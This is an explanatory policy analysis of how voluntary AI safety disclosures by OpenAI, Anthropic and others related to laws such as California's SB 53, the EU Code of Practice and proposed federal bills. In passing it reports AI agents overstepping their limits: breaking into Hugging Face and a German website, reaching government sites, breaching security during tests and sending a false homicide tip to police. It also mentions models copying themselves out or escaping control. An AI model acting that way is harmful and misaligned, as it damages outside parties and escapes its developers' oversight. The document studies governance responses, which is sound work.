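Anthropic presented its review as a response to OpenAI's and commended OpenAI for publishing. It said the facts gave it "cautious optimism" that better monitoring and controls could overcome this type of risk.

Neither company said it was publishing to avoid regulation, but a company with that motive would be unlikely to say so. OpenAI's lobbying is more informative. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that on 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, including incident reporting. By then, at least, OpenAI wasn't using its disclosures to argue that no law was needed, though it may still have hoped to influence what a law would contain.

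### What happened to the companies that disclosed

House members asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by 24 August, and the company handed over some of them a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he called the company's decision to continue testing "reckless" and complained that it had "redacted many important details". Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the senators by pointing to the report the company had already published, according to the Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging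 Face breach* (2026).

Hawley used the outside investigation against the company that had allowed it. He cited its findings on how the agents had coordinated, then cited its limits as a reason to demand more. He objected that the investigators couldn't question the model responsible for 95% of the attack activity. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* points out that their report didn't establish when OpenAI knew about its agents' behaviour. OpenAI's own technical report, which describes the June alert, better supports Hawley's charge that OpenAI knew and carried on.

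The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and could lead to civil penalties. The FTC has also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws.

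The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had been most open, may have begun before their disclosures, so it may not have been a response to them. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that it began in the summer. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) cites a New York Post report that it had been going on for months. Both accounts fit a start before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, links the investigation to scrutiny of incidents that companies had not previously disclosed, which suggests that secrecy also attracted attention. Engadget's report also mentions plans to send demands to other AI companies later. As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether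 it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*.

Both companies also interrupted their work. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says Anthropic also temporarily halted training. OpenAI paused part of the training of models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. It attributed the changes to the incident and to the abilities of its coming Astra model, and said they had brought significant costs and delays. These costs and delays came mostly from the failures, not from disclosing them. A developer that kept its failure secret would have had the same safety reasons to stop, though it could have carried on more easily.

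### Whether candour paid

Hawley had also asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had compromised outside systems such as websites. In late September, shortly before Hawley's deadline, OpenAI disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Keith reports that, according to OpenAI, the models accessed only public information and compromised nothing. This was much less serious than Google's break-ins, which Google had not thought worth announcing. OpenAI's threshold for disclosure had apparently fallen, and the Senate's questions are one likely reason. An inquiry that punishes a company for its first disclosure can therefore still lead to a second, though the second is hardly voluntary.

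The comparison between OpenAI and Google would discourage a developer deciding today whether to publish a similar failure, though it isn't quite fair. Senators quoted OpenAI's detailed reports and complained about the redactions, while Google said nothing for months and then faced some unfavourable news stories. But OpenAI's incident was far larger, and the victim had already announced the attack, which would have led to questions whatever OpenAI published. Anthropic is a better comparison with Google because it volunteered three incidents that resembled Google's. It was one of the first two companies to receive an FTC subpoena, but its later incidents may have contributed to that. Engadget mentions that Anthropic's models had tried to access government sites and that one had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police.

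The penalties so far have been fairly light. Mother Jones regards the Senate investigation as a mild concession to public opposition rather than a step towards meaningful regulation. The rewards have been even smaller, mostly praise from METR, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The FTC's interest in deception could change the balance. If it compares the companies' marketing with their internal records, a developer that advertised its safety while hiding a break-in would be worse off than one that had admitted the break-in. Until the FTC or a court penalises someone for concealment, a developer whose victims haven't noticed anything has little financial reason to disclose as Anthropic did.

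## From voluntary pledges to disclosure laws, 2023 to 2025

When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins in July 2026, Californian and European law already required both companies to disclose some of their safety work. Three years earlier, they had only made promises. If voluntary disclosure forestalls regulation, some bills in the intervening years should have failed, been delayed or lost their strictest requirements after developers pointed to what they were already doing. Disclosure could also have helped bring about the laws by giving legislators something to copy.

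### Federal pledges and the executive order

Seven companies made the first White House commitments on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), they promised to publish a report with each significant new model. The report would cover the model's safety evaluations, main limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and adversarial test results. Companies could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish.

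The promise applied only to models more powerful overall than those already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, it didn't require a company to publish a report on a new model that only matched GPT-4. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account, as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out.

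The commitments were to last only until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said that new laws would be necessary. A company could still have signed the commitments hoping they would become permanent. Quartz noted at the time that these companies had loudly embraced regulation, partly to help shape it.

Binding federal rules followed within about three months. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the federal government. If the companies had hoped to prevent such rules, they failed, although the order left public reporting voluntary. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The repeal followed a change of president, so it is weak evidence that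 voluntary disclosure had persuaded anyone that the reporting requirement was unnecessary.

In May 2024, at the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models before and after release. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, pointed out that the full agreement wasn't public and that the announcement specified no enforcement and no consequences for a company that disregarded the test results. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through on a similar 2023 pledge to Britain's institute, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had given the British testers any model before its release.

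Both agreements came while California was considering a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047. That fits the prediction that developers disclose more when a law becomes a real possibility. But governments convened the summit and ran the testing institutes, so the timing may have depended more on officials' schedules than on companies' fear of regulation.

### Two letters on the same day

SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a large model, install a way to shut the model down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. According to the Senate Rules Committee (2025), it would also have barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. The state attorney general would have received developers' safety plans and could have held developers liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times'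 *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

On 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to oppose the bill. It argued mainly that risks such as biological weapons concern national security and should be handled by the federal government. As evidence that the federal government was already acting, OpenAI cited the executive order and the voluntary commitments that it and other developers had made to the White House. It added that the commitments had reinforced its existing practices. This is close to what the forestalling explanation predicts, since a developer cited voluntary practice while opposing a binding rule.

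OpenAI also wrote that it supported federal regulation and had endorsed three federal bills. By its own description, the bills would give congressional backing to the testing institute, widen access to research resources and strengthen AI education. None of these measures would require disclosure. A legislator who followed OpenAI's advice in 2024 would have left public reporting voluntary, at least until Congress took up something stronger.

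Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on the same day and used the same voluntary practice to argue nearly the opposite. Anthropic (2024) told him that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs". It pointed out that some companies still had no safety framework, that others were vague about theirs, and that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its framework or test results. Anthropic considered it a major improvement that the bill would require companies to have a framework and be honest about it.

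Anthropic had been less favourable a month earlier. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill unless legislators amended it. It compared the bill's safety protocols with its own framework, those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the promises made in Seoul. It argued that companies could comply with a law requiring such documents because they were already writing them, but that the state should not dictate the contents because even the companies were still learning. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on its framework, and applying it to a product launch for the first time had exposed many ambiguities.

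Legislators then adopted many of Anthropic's amendments, and Anthropic judged the result about halfway between its proposal and the original bill. This is fairly direct evidence that a developer's experience with a voluntary framework helped soften a bill. Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern. ThePrint reported that Meta thought the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, an argument unrelated to voluntary disclosure.

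### What the veto message explains

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings, and he wanted rules based on empirical evidence. He didn't mention the White House commitments, the Seoul promises or any company's framework.

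Newsom came closest to citing voluntary cooperation as a reason for the veto when he noted that the US AI Safety Institute was developing guidance on national security risks. Anthropic had told him in August that this guidance would probably draw on the institute's collaboration with companies. This is the only visible evidence that voluntary cooperation influenced the veto, and it is weak. Newsom also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

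Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is easy to explain without voluntary disclosure, because he was under plenty of other pressure. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still saw substantial problems in the bill after its August amendments. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Members of California's delegation in Congress had urged a veto before the bill passed.

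Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047's threshold also fits poorly with his decision a year later to sign SB 53, which again covers only models above a computing threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for the largest companies. The legislature acknowledged in the new law that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future. Newsom may have changed his mind about thresholds after hearing from his experts, but the simpler explanation is that he had objected mostly to how much SB 1047 demanded. Veto messages are useful but incomplete evidence, because they contain the reasons a governor wants to give in public.

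### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and other experts, which published its final report on 17 June 2025. Wiener rewrote SB 53 the following month to incorporate the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

The working group cited alarming test results that developers had published voluntarily as evidence of growing risk, which a company hoping to forestall regulation would not have wanted. It wrote that the companies' "own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories". Senator Scott Wiener's office then included this passage in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* to promote the bill.

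Wiener's office also stated that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". The legislature linked the bill to those commitments in its findings too, and concluded that the gaps in voluntary reporting made "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" necessary.

The table compares the two bills with what Anthropic requested in July 2024. Its sources are the Senate analysis, Anthropic's letters, Wiener's release and the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

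| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Adopt one before training, with reasonable care to avoid harm | Publish one, with contents left to the company | Publish and follow one that covers ten topics; the company sets its own standards |
| Dangerous models | No release if the catastrophic risk is unreasonable | Before any harm, enforce only against false statements, a missing or ignored protocol, or imminent catastrophe | No ban on release; fines for breaking the company's own framework |
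| Liability after a catastrophe | Linked to the quality of the protocol | Linked to the quality of the protocol | No new liability |
| Outside audits | Compulsory | No request | Not required |
| Means of shutting a model down | Compulsory | No request | Not required |
| New state body | A Frontier Model Division, then a Board of Frontier Models | None | None; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services |
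| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Compulsory | Remove | Not required |
| Whistleblower protection | Includes contractors | Employees only | Employees only |

SB 53 is much closer to Anthropic's letter than to the bill Newsom vetoed. Even small details match, such as letting companies redact the published framework if they keep the full text for five years. The law is milder on liability than Anthropic wanted. Anthropic had called shared liability after a catastrophe "the core of the proposal", but SB 53 has no such provision.

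The resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic's letter caused the changes. Other companies may have wanted the same things, and the working group had its own reasons for recommending transparency. The bill's sponsors traced some of the required contents to the group's report and others to the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

The duties that legislators kept from SB 1047 are mostly ones that leading companies were already performing, such as publishing a framework and reporting test results. Legislators dropped most of the duties without a voluntary precedent, including the shutdown requirement and the checks on cloud customers. The exceptions are incident reports to the state and whistleblower protections, which they kept but weakened.

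Legislators also softened the bill in its last weeks. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, replaced public disclosure of risks from internal use with confidential summaries, and protected false statements that a company had made reasonably and in good faith.

The sponsors told senators that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The Chamber of Progress, a trade association, called an earlier version's requirements impractical and warned that publishing so much detail would help competitors and malicious actors. For the largest developers, the sponsors had the better case, since a company can meet the reporting duty with the system card it already publishes. Voluntary practice can thus make a law easier to pass by helping supporters answer the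 objection that compliance would cost too much.

### What developers wanted in 2025

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the main amendments, and was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic (2025) said that the law would formalise what Anthropic and several competitors already did, and that without the law, companies with increasingly powerful models might feel growing pressure to disclose less to compete.

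Anthropic also wanted developers to have to publish more detail about their tests than SB 53 required. That is hard to reconcile with trying to keep regulation as light as possible. It is equally consistent with wanting to bring about a law and with wanting to burden competitors.

OpenAI tried to have its voluntary agreements count as compliance. Its August 2025 *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* recommended that California treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed a framework such as the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI had partnered with the federal testing body, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and PYMNTS quotes it as having announced a week earlier that it intended to sign the Code.

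This request comes closest of any in these letters to forestalling regulation in the strict sense, since a voluntary agreement would have replaced a legal duty. The 2024 federal agreement had no published text and no known penalties. If California had accepted a similar agreement, a developer could have satisfied the state without the public being able to see what it had promised.

California accepted a much narrower version. For incident reporting only, SB 53 permits the Office of Emergency Services to let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's rules, provided the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. The law does not include OpenAI's proposal to count the EU Code.

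Accounts differ on how hard the other developers fought SB 53. Industry Insider described Meta and OpenAI as among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents. A Project Liberty newsletter reported that Wiener had written to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July to ask for their views, and that most industry executives remained neutral. Both accounts could be partly right if companies were cautious in public and tougher in private.

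The official record doesn't reliably show each company's position on the bill. The Senate's list of opponents, verified on 9 September, contains eight business groups and no frontier developer. One of the groups is TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. Anthropic had therefore endorsed a bill that its own trade association was working against. The Senate's list of supporters omits Anthropic, although the company had announced its support the day before.

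Spending records are no more precise. Meta reported spending $219,800 on lobbying in the first half of 2025, but its spokesperson wouldn't say whether it opposed any specific bill before the governor, according to ArcaMax. Technology companies and investors also put millions of dollars into political funds that support industry-friendly candidates. They would have had less reason to do so if they had believed voluntary disclosure was enough to prevent unwelcome laws.

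Another weakness of letters and testimony as evidence of motive is that a company chooses the arguments it expects to persuade a particular reader, such as a senator or governor. OpenAI may have cited its voluntary commitments in 2024 because it had made them partly to use in such arguments, or because they were convenient to add to a letter about federal authority. Companies' positions also change. By August 2026, OpenAI was claiming to support SB 53 and asking California to add to it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

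### Europe's Code of Practice

In Europe, voluntary disclosure came too late to prevent the AI Act. The EU already had an advanced draft when the seven companies made their White House commitments in July 2023. The Act required companies to manage serious risks, so their existing practice could influence only the details of the later Code of Practice.

METR sets passages from the Code beside the companies' frameworks, and some of the details look similar. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Most of the published frameworks already used thresholds of roughly this kind.

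In other respects the Code goes well beyond what companies had been doing, so their voluntary practice evidently didn't limit what it could require. Signatories must assess the risk that a model will manipulate people harmfully, a risk that only Google DeepMind and Nvidia, of the twelve companies, included in their frameworks. Kodama and Chen describe further requirements. Signatories must protect their models at least against non-state outsiders, such as criminals, and against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems. After a serious incident, they must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved it, then submit a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days.

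Much of this information never reaches the public. Wiener's office contrasted the EU's approach, in which developers give their safety plans privately to a government agency, with California's less detailed but public disclosures. If California had accepted a signature on the Code as full compliance, as OpenAI asked Newsom to do, OpenAI could have met its state obligations mainly by informing European officials, and could have chosen whether to publish anything for Californians.

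Meta refused to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, although it had made the White House commitments and published its own framework. The pledges it had accepted were either vague or let the company decide what to put in them, whereas the Code was specific and a regulator would use it to judge compliance. The EU AI Act still binds Meta, but its refusal suggests that earlier pledges attracted many signatories partly because they required little.

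### Whether disclosure delayed, shaped or softened the laws

The best evidence that voluntary disclosure delayed legislation would be legislators or governors giving it as a reason to wait, and Newsom did not. OpenAI offered him that argument, but so many others were arguing about innovation and federal authority that its effect is impossible to isolate. Even if disclosure explained all of California's delay, that delay lasted exactly one year, from the veto on 29 September 2024 to the signing of SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

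The White House commitments may have caused a longer delay at the federal level, where Congress has still not passed a general disclosure law, by making the matter seem less urgent. But no member of Congress is known to have said that they dropped a bill because of the commitments, and Congress has many other reasons for failing to pass technology laws.

The evidence that voluntary practice served as a template is much stronger. It includes the legislature's findings, the provision that accepts system cards, and Wiener's description of the bill. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into enforceable public accountability. The template seems to have mattered less in Europe, where the Code's requirements go further beyond existing practice.

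Whether voluntary practice also made California's law milder is harder to judge. SB 53 is far milder than SB 1047, and Anthropic used its experience with a voluntary framework to argue for flexible rules. But the leading companies already had frameworks in 2024, when the legislature passed the strict bill, so their existence alone can't explain why it passed a milder one in 2025. The main changes in between were the veto, the working group's report and the loss of the federal executive order. Most likely, the veto forced Wiener to write a milder bill, and he took its contents from voluntary practice. Without the frameworks, he might have had to choose between another strict bill and nothing.

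The loss of the executive order probably helped SB 53. In his veto message, Newsom had written that a California-only approach might be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress". When he signed SB 53, he again stressed the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. OpenAI's strongest argument in 2024 had been that the federal government was dealing with the problem. By September 2025, the order it had cited was gone. The voluntary commitments remained, but Newsom evidently didn't regard them as a substitute.

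Private drafts, with dates and the companies' comments, would show more precisely which changes developers obtained. Interviews with the governor's staff could reveal whether anyone cited system cards as a reason to accept less. Comparing subjects would also help. Developers disclose least about their training data, and California already had a law requiring generative AI developers to publish documentation about that data when the state passed SB 53, which covers catastrophic risk. The leading companies had volunteered more about catastrophic risk, so the forestalling explanation would predict this order. But copyright holders also had strong reasons to want the training-data law, and two laws are too few to separate the explanations.

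## Voluntary agreements and calls for binding law in 2026

California's disclosure law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, so voluntary disclosure could no longer prevent such a law there. Frontier developers still signed new voluntary agreements that year, mainly with the federal government, and OpenAI and Anthropic also asked Congress for binding rules. A company that discloses only to forestall regulation would have a reason to sign such agreements, but no reason to ask for a law.

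### Government testing before release

OpenAI and Anthropic had been sharing unreleased models since 2024 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. In spring 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to do the same, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. CAISI had fewer than 200 staff and had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give it versions of a model with weakened safeguards so that its staff can look for abilities such as designing biological weapons or automating cyberattacks.

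Officials therefore get evidence that the public doesn't. But the companies can withdraw at any time, and CAISI has no power to demand a model or delay a release. A developer that discovered a dangerous ability in its model could legally keep the model from CAISI and release it anyway.

The Next Web describes the testing as "a prophylactic against oversight", because several draft bills would make it compulsory, but concedes that the administration's preference for light regulation makes the threat of a law less credible. Any developer that wanted to avoid being treated like Anthropic also had reason to share its models, whatever Congress was likely to do. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow the use of its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

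The administration also considered an executive order on reviewing models before release, with options ranging from advice to compulsory approval. By 11 June President Trump had signed an order calling for voluntary measures, according to Quartz (2026). Developers can stay out of a voluntary scheme without breaking any rule, so such an order adds little to what CAISI could already do.

### The White House accord

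On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, signed a safety accord with Trump. It is 308 words long, according to Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists four commitments. Each company must:

- set up "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and how they behave
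- give an internal team the authority to apply the controls
- hire an outside auditor to assess whether the company has done both
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the team and review the auditor's reports.

The auditor reports its findings to the company's own directors, and none of the four commitments involves public disclosure. In 2023, most of these companies promised the Biden White House a public report on each significant new model. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the FTC, told the Los Angeles Times that the new accord lacks the earlier guidelines on tests and transparency reports. California's SB 53 already requires more public disclosure than the accord does, so signing adds no disclosure requirements for a company that complies with that law.

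The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. The Cato Institute notes that the FTC might punish a company for breaking a public promise, but asks whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action and who would decide whether controls are "robust". A new developer that never signed would have made no such promise. The White House didn't directly answer when a reporter asked how it would monitor the companies.

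The administration also seems to have regarded some nominally voluntary disclosure as mandatory. After Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House called such notification "not optional" and a national security obligation.

The Cato Institute comes close to recommending the accord as a way to forestall regulation. It welcomes a scheme that could punish bad actors and so ease the concerns behind calls for further rules. But its argument depends on the FTC enforcing the promises. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

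### An industry standards body

In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

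*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposed body, whose name is tentative, would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies based the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. But FINRA can fine or expel its members, a federal agency supervises it, and the law requires most brokers to join. The AI companies had announced no comparable powers for the new body. Without them, it would resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years more than a financial regulator.

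| Arrangement | What developers disclose | Who receives it | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by CAISI | Unreleased models, often with weakened safeguards | CAISI | None in law; a company can withdraw at any time |
| White House accord | Evidence about internal controls | An auditor the company chooses, then a committee of its board | None stated; the FTC might treat a broken promise as deceptive |
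| Planned standards authority | Probably test results and incidents, under standards that nobody has yet published | Not announced | Not announced |

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

As well as seeking voluntary cooperation, the administration used export controls on 12 June to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model with advanced hacking skills. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, says that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone, and calls the order a "de facto licensing regime". Anthropic suspended two models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day.

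Even a company that would prefer no regulation can want a law that protects it from this sort of order. A statute can specify which findings justify a suspension, require officials to treat competitors alike and let a court review the decision. The company already faces government intervention and wants to make it more predictable, which has little to do with forestalling regulation.

The administration acted because it was worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models, abilities that Anthropic itself had publicised. If an alarming result can lead to an unpredictable ban, developers have another reason to describe their results cautiously. Clear rules could therefore encourage disclosure, although a developer might still hide a result that it knew would trigger a suspension.

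### What OpenAI asked for

On 3 June OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed a national framework based on the state safety laws and a stronger CAISI. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance news site, reports that the blueprint included yearly outside audits and compulsory incident reports, but would have given CAISI no power to approve or block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised the blueprint's priorities, saying that it specified in far more detail how federal law would override state laws than how anyone would measure risk, set thresholds or qualify as an assessor.

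OpenAI went further on 9 September, when its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) and promised to keep supporting state bills until Congress acted. He asked Congress to legislate before it adjourned in December, and wrote that AI systems speeding up AI development required "more than voluntary commitments", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

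Some of the proposed duties would be new for the whole industry. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists compulsory monitoring for misaligned models (those pursuing aims their developer didn't intend), prompt written notice when a model bypasses security controls, and alignment evaluations as a condition of deployment. The notice requirement is much broader than incident reporting under the state laws, which mostly applies only to incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophe. It could well have applied to OpenAI itself, whose staff, The Business Times reports, had known for weeks that its agents had taken over a German website and had not disclosed it.

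OpenAI also backed four California bills, including some it had earlier lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Newsom signed two of them that week, SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for outside evaluations and audits of AI systems. OpenAI attributed its change of mind to the recent jump in what models could do. But it had also spent the summer answering questions about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Congress was already discussing new rules. Its support therefore came when legislation looked more likely, which is consistent with wanting to shape it.

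### What Anthropic asked for in June

Anthropic published a proposal eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, just before the suspension of its models. In the summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic said it had supported the state transparency laws but that transparency was no longer enough. The full framework (Anthropic, 2026) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The state laws' compute threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

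Under the framework, a developer would publish system cards and a safety framework, as leading companies already do. It would also publish a report at least every six months on the overall risk from its models, including substantially riskier ones it used only internally. Companies could redact the public version, but it would still have to let readers reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. That standard is demanding, and it comes close to defining substantive disclosure.

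An outside evaluator would review each report and publish its opinion. The evaluator could generally publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about the developer's behaviour during the review. Anthropic was thus asking Congress to require something its own safety framework had not promised in 2025.

Anthropic asked for less on incident reporting. It proposed a 15-day deadline and largely copied the state definition of a critical safety incident, but its version would count theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. Loss of control would still count only if it caused death or injury. The proposed duty would therefore probably not have covered the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed a month later, in July.

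To stop a dangerous model, the framework also suggested that lawmakers could let an agency impose fines, block new releases until a developer corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. They could require the agency to go to court first to prevent abuse. Anthropic recommended penalties that rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue, which would cost a large developer far more than California's $1 million maximum.

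### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the bill represented the June proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department.

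The controversial part limited when the government could stop a model. The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and it had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It also had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that an order would cause the developer, users and the public, but the draft didn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

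In June, Anthropic had suggested that an agency might act if an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. A test that requires the catastrophe to be imminent is much harder to meet. A model that could help someone make a pathogen might pose a serious risk for months before anyone could show that an attack was about to happen.

The draft would also override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says this contradicts the June framework, in which Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The framework did allow preemption, but only if the federal law matched its strongest measures. The draft appears to fail that condition because evaluators would certify their own qualifications, whereas the framework had discussed standards, licensing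 and ratings to stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

Critics also objected that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits, but he called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had proposed, according to CNA. Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the bill's preemption wording, which it called "not precise enough", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* (2026).

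### The FRONTIER Act and the fight over state laws

Critics mostly compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. Trahan said that news of Mythos's hacking abilities motivated her to join him, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Anthropic's published findings thus helped produce a federal bill.

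The two representatives released a discussion draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. They argued that people's protection shouldn't depend on their "zip code", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected that technology companies would use the provision to challenge state laws in court.

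The version introduced on 23 July barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Hashim expects the bill to override all three laws. It would leave alone state rules on matters such as child protection.

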